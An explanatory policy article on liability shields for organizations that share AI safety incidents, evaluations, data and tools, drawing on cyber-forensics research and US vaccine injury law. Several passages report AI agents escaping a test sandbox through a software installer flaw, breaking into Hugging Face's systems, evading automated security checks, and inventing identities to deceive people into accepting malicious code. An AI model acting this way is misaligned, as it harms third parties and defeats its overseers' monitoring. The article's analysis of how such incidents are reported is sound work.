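# Liability protections for contributors to shared AI safety resources

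## What is a shared AI safety resource, and what legal risk does a contributor take?

A shared AI safety resource is information or a tool that several organizations use to make their AI systems safer, such as an exchange for incident reports, a common set of tests, a dataset, a safety model that anyone can run, or a clearinghouse for newly found vulnerabilities. A contributor is a firm or person who adds something to it. AI developers often learn about a danger before anyone else does. For example, a company may find a way around its own model's safeguards, or discover that a program it is testing has entered a third party's computers. Other companies running similar models would be safer if they knew.

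Contributing material to a shared AI safety resource may help an injured person win a lawsuit, draw a regulator's attention or break a promise to a customer, and cooperation between rivals can raise problems under competition law. A liability shield is any legal rule that reduces these risks. Governments have granted shields to vaccine makers, nuclear plant operators and pilots who report hazards, among others, and some specialists now want them for AI. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked better sharing of information and incidents second in importance among the field's security needs. According to the paper, a failure that one organization discovers often stays unknown to the others until it happens again. The paper lists antitrust concerns, liability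 exposure and contract terms as legal barriers to sharing, and suggests protection for those who report in good faith.

### Four kinds of contribution

Incident information is an account of something that went wrong or of a near miss, meaning an event that could have caused harm but did not. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. (An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision.) OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on July 21 that the intruder came from one of its model tests, and promised a technical report. According to Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox*, OpenAI had sealed the test environment off from the internet except for a utility that installs software packages, and the models got out through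 a previously unknown flaw in that utility. Other labs can use these details to find and close the same opening in their own systems. On July 30 the developer Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and encouraged other labs to review their records too.

Evaluations test what a model can do and how its safeguards fail. METR and Redwood Research, two research organizations, examined how OpenAI's agents behaved during the Hugging Face breach. They found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies and put less effort into avoiding humans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Outside testers also contribute reports of individual flaws. An attack that works on one system will often work on another, so a researcher may want to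 warn a dozen organizations, and filling in their forms can take a day or more. That burden led to the common reporting tool described in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*.

Data contributions include logs, collections of known attacks and training examples. The best-documented legal dispute over a shared dataset concerns Stanford Cars, an ordinary research collection rather than a safety one. It contains 8,144 photographs, reportedly assembled by Stanford University researchers, and Hugging Face offered it for public download. Safety researchers have asked for more sensitive data. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called on OpenAI to release the agents' traces, the step-by-step records of what they did, for the whole research community to study. According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI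 $100mn for hacking it*, neither this demand nor his accompanying demand for money was a lawsuit.

The last kind of resource is safety tools and models. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* invites members to contribute to a shared collection of openly available models, tools and techniques for defending software and agents. The Alliance, a Linux Foundation project, had more than 120 member organizations by August 2026, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. Its members have also drafted a plan for a confidential incident pool, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, which the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened for comment that month.

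### How contributing can hurt the contributor

Most American lawsuits over accidental harm rest on negligence. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care and fell short of it, and that the failure caused the damage. An incident report can help with the hardest part of that proof, because it records what the firm knew and what it did next. A disclosure may also alert people that they have a claim. In November 2025 OpenAI and Mixpanel, a data analytics company, disclosed a data breach. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Vendor Mixpanel Face Lawsuit After Data Breach* reported that a California resident, Jon Woodard, sued both companies over the breach itself on December 1. He alleged negligence, breach of an implied contract and unjust enrichment, according to Top Class Actions (2025).

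Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product can owe compensation however careful it was, provided that the plaintiff proves the defect and shows that it caused the injury. American product liability law mixes strict and fault-based liability. Courts are strictest about manufacturing faults, while disputes over a product's design or missing warnings often depend on what was reasonable. Plaintiffs have begun to bring product liability claims over chatbots. According to Tech Observer, Paul Hebert alleges that ChatGPT harmed him psychologically through defective design and a failure to warn, and he filed his case alongside similar ones that California courts are handling together. In *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency, asked what role strict and fault-based liability should each play when AI causes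 harm, and left the answer to courts and legislatures. A firm that gives away a safety filter therefore cannot be certain which standard it would face if the filter failed and someone was harmed.

Discovery is the stage before trial in which each side can compel the other to answer questions under oath and hand over relevant documents, including emails, test results and draft reports. Confidential exchanges with a lawyer for legal advice are normally exempt, but a firm usually loses the exemption if it shares them with outsiders. Putting an internal investigation into a shared pool can therefore open it to every later plaintiff. US evidence rules generally let a plaintiff use a company's own statements against it.

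OpenAI, for example, acknowledged in its technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion that it had missed and failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). About a month later, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running out of control. The timing does not prove that LASST relied on the technical report, though such an admission is what a plaintiff hopes to find. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. It also cited the report in its own defense, as evidence of how it had responded, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI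 Sued for AI Agent Hacks*.

Regulators can also use a firm's disclosures against it. In the same week, Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. He cited the Hugging Face intrusion, which OpenAI had publicly acknowledged, and other incidents. A firm that reports to a government agency also risks having its report made public, because anyone can request the agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act or its state counterparts. The federal act exempts trade secrets and confidential business information, but the agency decides whether an exemption applies, subject to court review.

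Other people may have rights in the material itself. The traces that Delangue requested might well include passwords and personal data, because Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached internal datasets and service credentials. In a copyright suit over the Stanford Cars dataset, EVOX Productions, which makes images of cars, alleges that 225 of the photographs are its own and that users downloaded the set from Hugging Face at least 90,000 times, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Hugging Face open-source AI platform dragged into AI Copyright Wars* (2026). ChatGPT Is Eating the World later reported that EVOX obtained a default because Hugging Face did not answer the complaint, so the default settles little about whether hosting the photographs was lawful.

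An evaluator can breach a contract during the test, before there is anything to share. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published an account of an agent that invented identities and messaged real people to get malicious code accepted. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access to measure what the agent could do. GitHub, the code-hosting site where the agent was active, reportedly confirmed a breach of its terms. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* suggests that breach of contract may be the most immediate legal claim in such cases.

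Contributors who cooperate with rivals also face a risk under antitrust law, the American name for competition law. It forbids certain agreements between competitors, and a private plaintiff who wins can collect three times the loss. Sharing details of a software flaw is very different from fixing prices, but competitors at the same meeting could start discussing release dates, which is riskier.

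The table shows how these routes apply to the four kinds of contribution. Some of the risks it lists have already led to lawsuits, and others are possibilities that a firm's lawyers would raise.

| Route | Incident information | Evaluations | Data | Safety tools or models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence or product liability suit | A victim learns whom to sue | A user relies on a passing result and comes to harm | Faulty data leads to a harmful model | A filter fails and someone suffers a loss |
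| Discovery | The report shows what the firm knew, and when | Results show that the firm knew of a flaw before release | Logs document the event step by step | Design notes list known weaknesses |
| Regulatory enforcement | The account reveals a breach of a statute | A failed test contradicts a public safety claim | The set shows unlawful collection | The firm overstated what the tool does |
| Public-records request | A journalist obtains a report filed with an agency | A rival obtains results given to a government tester | Raw logs leave the agency's files | Little added risk if the tool is already public |
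| Privacy | The report identifies affected people | Test prompts come from real users | Traces and chats contain personal details | A model reproduces personal data from its training |
| Copyright | Little risk in most cases | Test questions copy protected works | The set includes protected works | The code or model includes others' work |
| Contract | The firm owes the victim or a supplier confidentiality | Testing breaks a platform's terms | A customer agreement forbids reuse | A supplier's license forbids redistribution |
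| Antitrust | Rivals learn each other's release plans | Rivals agree on the score that permits a release | Rivals exchange sensitive usage figures | Rivals agree to shut out a competing supplier |

EVOX sued over an act of sharing, while Woodard, Hebert, LASST and the Florida attorney general went to court over what a company or its product had done. These two kinds of case call for different remedies.

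### Forms of shield, applied to one case

To illustrate the difference, suppose a lab's agent leaves its test environment and enters a logistics company's server. The lab sends a report to an exchange that twelve other developers use. In it, the lab explains how the agent got out, admits that its engineers ignored two alerts the week before, and names the logistics company and the security flaw in its server. The report leaks. The company sues for $40 million over the intrusion, and for another $5 million because a large customer read the report and left.

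The $40 million claim is underlying liability, which is legal exposure for harm that the contributor's product or conduct caused. It would exist even if the lab had kept silent, although the logistics company might never have found out whom to sue. The $5 million claim is sharing liability, which is exposure that the contribution itself created. The use of the report as evidence in the $40 million claim is also sharing liability, because the contribution gave the logistics company a written admission that the engineers had ignored the alerts.

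It is uncertain whether the lab would be held liable for the intrusion. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) examines whether a company is exposed under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against unauthorized access, when the intruder is an autonomous agent. The question is difficult because the act's central offenses require intent or knowledge. Anthropic has also warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). In California, a state law stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The LASST suit may not settle the question of damages, because LASST wants a court order against future intrusions and Hugging Face is not a party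 (Business Today, *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*).

**Immunity** bars a claim, usually with exceptions. If a statute forbade suits over good-faith reports to a recognized exchange, a court would dismiss the $5 million claim early, but the lab would still face the $40 million one. A broader statute could also bar claims over the intrusion, as a reward for reporting it. The logistics company would then bear its own losses unless it could prove willful misconduct, the usual exception, which covers intentional wrongdoing or disregard of a known and serious risk. The case would center on whether ignoring the two alerts met that standard.

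**A safe harbor** protects only those who meet its stated conditions. If the conditions were to warn the affected company within 72 hours and to remove its name from anything shared, this lab would lose its protection for failing the second. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends a private version for outside evaluators, in which an AI provider publishes rules for testing and promises a liability exception to those who follow them. That promise binds only the provider that makes it, so it would not stop the logistics company from suing.

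**An affirmative defense** is one that the lab has to raise and prove after it is sued, for instance by showing that its test environment met a recognized security standard. The lab may win, but only after paying lawyers through discovery and perhaps a trial. The term overlaps with safe harbor, since a statute can set conditions for protection and require the defendant to prove it met them.

**A reporting privilege** keeps the report from being used as evidence or disclosed to the public. The logistics company could not show a jury the admission about the alerts, but it could still prove the same fact by demanding the alert logs and questioning the engineers under oath. A privilege does not in principle change the underlying liability, but it can hurt a plaintiff who, without seeing the report, does not know which logs to ask for.

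**A liability cap** limits the damages a defendant can owe. With a $10 million cap on the intrusion claim, the lab would pay $10 million, and the logistics company would bear the other $30 million itself or seek it from its insurer.

**Indemnity** means that someone else pays what the lab owes. If the government has promised to do so, the logistics company collects its full $40 million from public money. The company recovers more than it would under a cap, but the lab has less financial reason to fix its alerts unless it must pay a first portion itself.

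A legislature can aim most of these devices at either kind of liability, so the label alone gives little idea of who will bear the loss. Among the few people who raised safe harbors in comments to NTIA, views differed roughly by kind of liability. Some doubted that AI companies should have a safe harbor for harm connected with their systems, while a number supported one for researchers who test those systems in good faith. NTIA added that a safe harbor might encourage companies to share safety information with each other, and asked that affected people have a say in the design. People harmed by AI have a stake in that design because they often cannot prove, or even recognize, that an AI system was responsible, and disclosures are one of the few ways they can find out.

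### Voluntary sharing and mandatory reporting

The lab in the invented case chose to tell the exchange, but a firm may also have a legal duty to tell a regulator. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It defines information sharing as the ongoing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Participants both give and receive information, usually before any particular event forces them to share. The Forum's members do this under a voluntary agreement of March 2025. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notification to a designated authority that a qualifying incident has occurred. The obligation to report generally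 comes from law, although a firm can also report by choice. The Forum uses a third term, incident response, for containing an incident and recovering from it.

Reporting of the July intrusion may have been partly compulsory and partly voluntary. Victims in Britain and the European Union have the same duty to notify the authorities of a personal data breach when the attacker is an AI agent, as Mondaq explains. OpenAI's duty was less clear. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but only once a model is on the market. OpenAI said that the main model involved was an internal research model that it had never released, The Next Web reported. Other labs may therefore learn much of what a lab finds in its own testing only if that lab volunteers the information. Liability shields matter most for these voluntary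 disclosures, though they can also affect how frank a lab is in a report that the law requires.

The Forum wants to keep a firm boundary between voluntary sharing and mandatory reporting. It argues that voluntary channels are better suited to near misses and minor anomalies, and that sharing quickly loses its value when participants fear penalties, competitive harm or lawsuits. It warns in particular that firms will limit what they say if sharing information can accidentally trigger a reporting duty. The reasoning is plausible, but the Forum's members would have to make the mandatory reports, so they gain from keeping the triggers narrow. A legislature could address the concern by providing that a message to an exchange does not itself count as notice to a regulator. It would have to preserve the duty to report the incident, because otherwise a firm could tell its competitors and never tell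 the government.

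## Why do firms hold back, and when would a liability limit change their choice?

A firm that contributes to a shared safety resource pays the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to other firms and their users. The lab in the invented case could not charge the twelve other developers that learned from its report. Economists call this a public good problem. Each lab would rather read the others' reports than write its own, so together they produce fewer than would be best for all of them. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) describe pooled, anonymized incident data as a public good of this kind in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, their plan for insuring AI agents. Many of them work in insurance and would profit from having the data, though the reasoning does not depend on that.

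Legal risk makes the problem worse by adding to the costs that the contributor bears alone. A liability shield can remove some of that risk, but whether this changes the firm's decision depends on how large the risk is compared with the firm's other reasons for sharing or keeping quiet.

### The contribution decision

A firm that considers only its own interest will contribute if

**B > C + qL**

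B is the firm's private benefit from contributing, such as access to other firms' reports or a better relationship with regulators. C is the cost of contributing, which includes staff time, secrets that rivals might learn and embarrassment. q is the chance that contributing leads to a legal loss the firm would otherwise have avoided, and L is the size of that loss, so qL is the expected legal loss. The inequality does not include the benefit to everyone else, so a firm may stay out even when its report would be very valuable.

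The figures below are illustrative, with money in millions of dollars.

| Case | B | C | q | L | C + qL | Does the firm contribute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2% | 50 | 1.2 | No |
| Shield | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2% | 50 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Shield, but little private benefit | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2% | 50 | 0.3 | No |

Without a liability shield, the expected legal loss is $1 million, twice what the firm gains by contributing. A shield that cuts the chance of the loss to 0.2% reduces the expected loss to $100,000, and the firm contributes. The firm breaks even when the chance of the loss is 0.6%. If a weaker shield only halved the chance, to 1%, the firm would still not contribute, so a legislature could grant protection without getting any contributions.

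In the last case, contributing costs the firm $0.2 million and brings a benefit of $0.1 million, so the firm would stay out even if the law removed all of its legal risk. The obstacle is then secrecy, reputation or rivalry. For example, according to Trout and colleagues, the federal McCarran-Ferguson Act already lets American insurers pool claims data without breaking antitrust law. Cyber insurers still kept their loss data to themselves for years, because a company that knows more about losses than its rivals can set better prices. Several large cyber insurers formed a data-sharing partnership, CyberAcuView, only in 2021.

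Trout and colleagues think pooling data should be easier for AI. Data about AI systems goes out of date within months, so firms gain less by hoarding it, and a figure such as how often a model invents facts neither helps attackers nor identifies anyone. This argument is more convincing for the statistics that insurers want than for a lab's account of an escape, which might describe an unrepaired flaw or an unreleased model.

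The inequality leaves out a shield's cost to injured people, who would have collected part of the money the firm saves. If the firm would otherwise have kept silent, those people lose nothing, because they wouldn't have had the evidence anyway. But the shield also protects firms whose private benefit is above $1.2 million, which would have contributed without it. In the example, claimants against each of those firms lose up to $0.9 million in expectation, and the pool gains no additional report.

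### What lawyers do after a cyberattack

The most detailed evidence that fear of lawsuits suppresses safety information comes from cybersecurity. A company that suffers an attack usually needs outside forensic investigators to work out how the intruder got in. If a lawyer hires and directs them, the company can argue that the exemptions for confidential legal advice or lawsuit preparation keep the investigators' findings out of discovery. Many companies therefore call a lawyer first, often through their insurer's hotline.

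This argument sometimes fails. In 2019 an intruder stole the personal data of 100 million customers of Capital One, an American bank. The bank and its law firm hired the security company Mandiant, which investigated under the lawyers' direction and wrote a report on where the bank's defenses had failed. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give the report to customers who were suing it, because the bank had not shown that the report would have been substantially different if nobody had expected a lawsuit.

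*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines how lawyers behave under this uncertainty. The three researchers and a colleague did 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes between 2020 and 2022. According to a companion paper, *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), the sample consisted of 28 lawyers, 20 incident responders, 16 people from insurance and 5 others, including regulators. The researchers reached about two-thirds of the law firms and forensic companies that worked with more than two major cyber insurers. They also sent participants a summary of the findings and asked for corrections.

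None of the 23 lawyers questioned in detail about handling breaches always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One lawyer said that about three-quarters of cases produced a written report before the Capital One ruling and at most a quarter do now. A forensic investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

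Even when investigators wrote a report, lawyers shaped the wording. One lawyer asked for no adjectives or adverbs. A former investigator recalled spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want the report to call a particular server vulnerable. Several lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. If a company receives nine recommendations and carries out three, and one of the other six would have stopped the next attack, the list becomes evidence of negligence.

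These habits leave few reports, and those few are unrepresentative. Some lawyers were more willing to request a report when the company had strong security, and several avoided one when the investigation had found very poor security or a careless response. A pool of such reports would contain too few of the failures that other firms could learn most from.

The lack of written reports also affects the company that was attacked. Investigators told Schwarcz and colleagues that technical staff use written findings to get money for repairs and to check progress months later, and that spoken advice is lost when employees leave. Insurers lose information that could show them which defenses prevent losses. One of the largest American cyber insurers sees a forensic report in fewer than 5% of claims, according to Woods and colleagues. One regulator said they usually no longer asked whether a report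 existed.

Lawyers describe confidentiality more favorably. According to guidance on JD Supra, a site that publishes articles by law firms, its purpose is to allow candid legal analysis, not to hide damaging facts. Many of the lawyers interviewed thought that companies could get adequate security advice orally or in a lawyer's memo, but several investigators and some of the lawyers disagreed. Both groups have a financial interest in the question, since investigators sell reports and lawyers charge for helping to keep findings confidential.

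The interviews provide strong evidence that many specialists avoid creating records because of litigation, but they do not show how common each practice is across the industry or how much it harms security. Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that their method limits what they can conclude about prevalence and causes. They did not measure whether companies without reports suffered more attacks, so the evidence on how many attacks result is much weaker. They also did not interview companies' own general counsels, who might have explained why their employers accept the outside lawyers' advice.

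### What the interviews imply for a shield

Two of the findings complicate the case for legal protection. First, most cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit, and few of the lawsuits reach discovery, so the real q may be much lower than the lawyers' caution suggests. Second, the law firms that insisted most on confidentiality tended to handle small incidents, where costly litigation is least likely. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that these firms may be protecting their own business, since their control of the response depends on clients believing that only a lawyer can keep what the investigation finds secret.

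A firm acts on the legal risk as its lawyer describes it. The lawyer will be blamed if a report surfaces in court but will get no credit if the report prevents an attack on someone else. A liability shield with vague conditions might therefore reduce the actual risk without changing the lawyer's advice. To change the advice, the conditions have to be clear enough for a cautious lawyer to rely on before any court has interpreted them.

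Companies face a similar legal risk when they check their security before any attack, because courts rarely treat the results as confidential. Yet most interviewees thought this risk had little effect on whether companies did the checks, because preventing an attack was worth far more than the possible harm in court (in the inequality, B outweighed qL). Schwarcz and colleagues therefore oppose extending new protection to work done before an incident. Some lawyers did, however, soften the language of bad results or leave them in draft. These findings give reason to doubt that, without a liability shield, AI labs would stop testing their models, though they might still decline to share the results.

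Protection for sharing a report with an exchange also does little good if a lawyer has already stopped anyone from writing it. In the earlier example of the escaped agent, a lab that expected a lawsuit could tell its engineers to repair the test environment and discuss the cause only by phone. The lab would then have very little to share, however generous the protection.

Trout and colleagues see no reason to think AI will avoid this problem. They want investigators of an AI incident to reconstruct what the agent did, step by step, and check whether the company ignored warnings from its own tests. A plaintiff would look for the same facts. They recommend that governments adjust liability and discovery rules so that firms no longer benefit from hiding what they learn.

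Records can also protect the firm that keeps them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety documentation reduces a responsible AI developer's legal exposure because it helps show that the developer took reasonable care. Keeping quiet about safety because competitors do the same is a poor defense. In a 1932 case, an American court found a tugboat owner at fault for having no working radio receiver, although tugboats commonly lacked one, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. The argument for documentation fits the lawyers' behavior in the interviews, where good security made a written report more likely. Records offer less protection to a firm that was careless. The hardest reports to obtain are therefore often those in which an injured person has the strongest claim, which creates pressure for protections that also cover liability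 for the injury.

### What happens when a shield also covers the harm

The inequality concerns liability for sharing. Some proposals for AI would also protect firms from underlying liability, which can affect how careful they are. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that a developer has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and that a precaution costing $3 million would halve that chance. The precaution would reduce expected harm by $5 million, from $10 million to $5 million.

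Suppose a precaution costs $3 million and prevents $5 million in expected harm. A developer that has to pay for the harm will take the precaution, because doing so saves it $2 million. An immune developer would be spending $3 million to protect other people, and may decide against it, leaving society with an expected net loss of $2 million. This is an example of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. The people who are harmed also receive no compensation.

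A broad shield could still be worthwhile if it brought in reports that a narrower shield would not, and those reports were worth more than $2 million. That might happen where a firm's main risk in reporting is that victims would learn whom to sue. If protecting the act of sharing is enough to get the firm to contribute, as in the second row of the table, immunity for the harm adds the $2 million loss without any further contribution.

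Unlike the two firms in this example, real firms may be unable to pay the full damages or may have other reasons to take care. The precaution reduces the chance of disaster by half a percentage point, so it pays for itself if the developer would lose more than $600 million in a disaster, counting both legal damages and its other losses.

Limited assets can make liability ineffective. A startup worth $200 million cannot lose more than that, whatever a court awards. The precaution reduces its expected damages by only $1 million, so it will not spend the $3 million even if it is fully liable. Immunity would not make this startup less careful, but it would deprive victims of the $200 million they might have collected. A $500 million liability cap has a similar effect on a larger company, because the precaution then saves it only $2.5 million in expected damages, less than the $3 million cost.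 Taxpayers may bear much of the remaining loss because, as Trout and colleagues point out, a government cannot credibly promise to refuse help after a disaster.

Insurance can weaken or restore a developer's incentive to take a precaution. If the premium stays the same either way, the developer saves nothing by taking it. But the precaution cuts the insurer's expected claims from $10 million to $5 million, so an insurer that can verify it could offer a discount, and a discount of more than $3 million would persuade the developer to act. In the United States, malpractice insurers and anesthesiologists began a project that analyzed confidential claims to find safer practices, and doctors who adopted them paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Anesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues report that many observers regard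 such insurer-led work as a major cause, although medicine changed in other ways over those decades.

In that case, liability encouraged the pooling of safety information because the insurers wanted to reduce the claims they had to pay. A broad immunity would remove much of firms' reason to buy liability insurance, and with it the insurers' interest in checking safety. For this reason, Trout and colleagues warn against giving firms blanket immunity in exchange for certification against a standard. Certification shows only whether a firm met the standard when it was checked, so it would not replace the continued checking that insurers have reason to do when they expect to pay claims.

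Concern for its reputation may keep even an immune developer careful. A large AI company could lose far more than $600 million in sales and market value after a disaster, so it would buy the precaution anyway. This incentive is weaker if the public cannot tell who was responsible, or if people lose trust in every AI company and the one at fault bears only part of the damage. Fear of bad publicity also discourages sharing, because it raises a firm's C.

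### Subsidies, mandates and anonymous submission

A shield reduces qL, but governments and exchanges can also change the other terms. The next table shows what each approach would need to achieve on its own, using the same illustrative figures of $0.2 million for C and $1 million for unshielded legal risk.

| Approach | What it changes | Firm with B = $0.5m | Firm with B = $0.1m |
|---|---|---|---|
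| Shield | Lowers qL | Joins if q falls below 0.6% | Stays out at any q |
| Subsidy | Raises B | Joins for more than $0.7m | Joins for more than $1.1m |
| Mandate | Adds an expected penalty for silence | Reports if that penalty exceeds $0.7m | Reports if it exceeds $1.1m |
| Anonymous submission | Lowers q and the reputational part of C | Joins if C + qL falls below $0.5m | Joins if C + qL falls below $0.1m |

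**A subsidy** can persuade a firm to contribute when no shield would. It need not be cash. An exchange can raise B by sending contributors useful analysis, or by admitting only firms that contribute, though the second method keeps safety information from everyone else. Gekker and colleagues favor public investment in security measures that individual AI companies cannot justify commercially. Subsidies work well with a shield. If a shield cuts the expected legal loss to $0.1 million, the firm with little private benefit needs a subsidy of just over $0.2 million to join, instead of $1.1 million. It is hard to tie the subsidy to quality, because a firm can collect the money for a report that leaves out its worst mistakes.

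Governments could also pay for the investigation itself. Woods and colleagues suggest public inquiries into cyber failures, modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents and recommends improvements. The company would have less control over what the investigators recorded, but it would have to give them access.

A mandate lets authorities fine firms that don't report incidents. If the authorities would discover 5% of unreported incidents, the fine would have to exceed $14 million to persuade the firm with the larger private benefit to report, and $22 million to persuade the firm with the smaller one. A near miss inside a lab is harder to detect than an incident with a visible victim because it may leave no outside trace. Even a very large fine has little effect if the chance of discovery is close to zero.

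Trout and colleagues nevertheless doubt that developers will volunteer near misses that could damage their reputations, and conclude that some disclosure will have to be compulsory. They formally recommend mandatory reporting of severe incidents alongside a voluntary, anonymized database. The database brings their position closer to that of the Frontier Model Forum, which prefers voluntary channels. A mandate cannot easily make firms report candidly, because each firm decides what to investigate. Schwarcz and colleagues warn that any data a firm fails to collect at the time may be lost for good.

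**Anonymous submission** can work when firms mainly fear embarrassment. Suppose that $0.15 million of the $0.2 million cost is reputational and that anonymity removes it. The firm with a benefit of $0.1 million would then join if q fell below 0.1%. Trout and colleagues consider anonymizing incident data a solvable engineering problem and cite aviation's reporting schemes as precedents. Anonymity may be harder to achieve in AI because, by their figures, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so readers may recognize the lab from the details of the incident. Removing those details can make the report useless to anyone trying to fix the same flaw. If the exchange keeps a record of who submitted what, a court might also order it to reveal the name.

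Schwarcz and colleagues propose keeping materials produced in responding to an incident out of lawsuits, even if the company shows them to insurers or regulators. In return, the company would have to disclose specified evidence about what happened. In their more ambitious version, a separate process would preserve server logs and copies of disks, which plaintiffs could obtain through discovery. An injured customer would still have to pay an expert to interpret them, an expense that the company's own written report would have saved. They therefore raise the possibility of requiring automated tools that turn the raw data into a readable account.

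## How do the liability shields for vaccines and other medical countermeasures work?

American vaccine law limits or removes a manufacturer's liability for injuries, and deals much less with its records. This is roughly the opposite of the proposal from Schwarcz and colleagues, which would protect a company's records but leave it liable for the attack.

Vaccines fit poorly with ordinary liability law. Millions of healthy people take them, and a very small number suffer serious harm even when the manufacturer has done nothing wrong. Vaccines also protect unvaccinated people by reducing the spread of disease, but the manufacturer cannot charge those people for the benefit. A firm that gives away an AI safety tool faces a similar mismatch between its gains and its potential liability. Congress wrote four vaccine shields between 1976 and 2005, and each of the later ones responded to a gap in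 earlier law.

### Swine flu, 1976

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of an influenza strain that scientists thought was related to the virus behind the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford proposed vaccinating the whole country. Insurers then refused to cover the manufacturers against lawsuits over the vaccine, and the manufacturers would not supply it uninsured. In August Congress made the federal government the defendant in those lawsuits instead of the manufacturers.

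An injured person could now sue only the United States. The claimant could use any legal theory that state law would have allowed against the manufacturer, including strict liability. A judge decided the case without a jury. The arrangement was close to an indemnity, but the government could recover its costs from a manufacturer that had been negligent or had broken its contract, which left manufacturers some financial reason to take care.

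Vaccination began on October 1 and reached roughly 45 million people in eleven weeks. No pandemic came, and officials stopped the program in December after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves, sometimes causing paralysis. Researchers later estimated that the vaccine caused about one extra case for every 100,000 people who received it. More than 4,000 people filed claims, and the government paid a little under $100 million, or about $2 per person vaccinated.

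The episode is good evidence that a liability shield can get firms to release a product they are holding back, since the manufacturers had said insurance was the obstacle and vaccinations started within two months of the new law. Injured people fared less well. In 1978 the government agreed that people with Guillain-Barré syndrome did not have to prove negligence, but it still disputed whether the vaccine had caused many of the illnesses, and some cases were still in court well into the 1980s.

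### Childhood vaccines, 1986

The swine flu law covered a single program, so manufacturers of routine childhood vaccines remained fully liable. Their problems centered on the DTP vaccine, which protects against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Plaintiffs filed nine suits against DTP manufacturers between 1978 and 1981, and were filing more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew, and the third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), an overview by the health policy research organization KFF, attributes public alarm partly to sensationalized television programs and notes that the remaining manufacturers raised their prices.

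Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. It created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP), a no-fault fund, and made most injured people apply to the fund before they could sue a manufacturer.

A claimant files a petition with the US Court of Federal Claims, where one of eight specialized officers, called special masters, decides it. The claimant does not have to show that anyone was at fault. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes a table that lists injuries and how soon after vaccination each must begin. If an injury matches the table, the special master usually presumes that the vaccine caused it. Other claimants must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused the injury, which is the ordinary civil standard. The program typically pays claimants' lawyers even when the claim fails. It caps compensation for pain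 and suffering, and for a death, at $250,000, and Congress has never raised that figure.

Claimants can reject the result and sue, but the act makes those suits harder to win. A manufacturer is not liable for unavoidable side effects of a vaccine that was properly made and carried proper warnings, and it does not have to warn patients directly. Complying with federal safety rules generally protects it from punitive damages.

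An excise tax on each dose pays for the fund. By KFF's figures, the program had made 12,409 payments worth $4.89 billion by the end of fiscal year 2025, an average of about $394,000, and the fund still held $4.66 billion. The program had found 48% of decided petitions eligible for compensation. Until 1997 the tax varied by vaccine, from a few cents to $4.56 for DTP, roughly in line with expected claims. It is now 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents. The flat rate is simpler, but a manufacturer no longer pays more if its vaccine injures more people, so the tax gives it no reason to make the vaccine safer.

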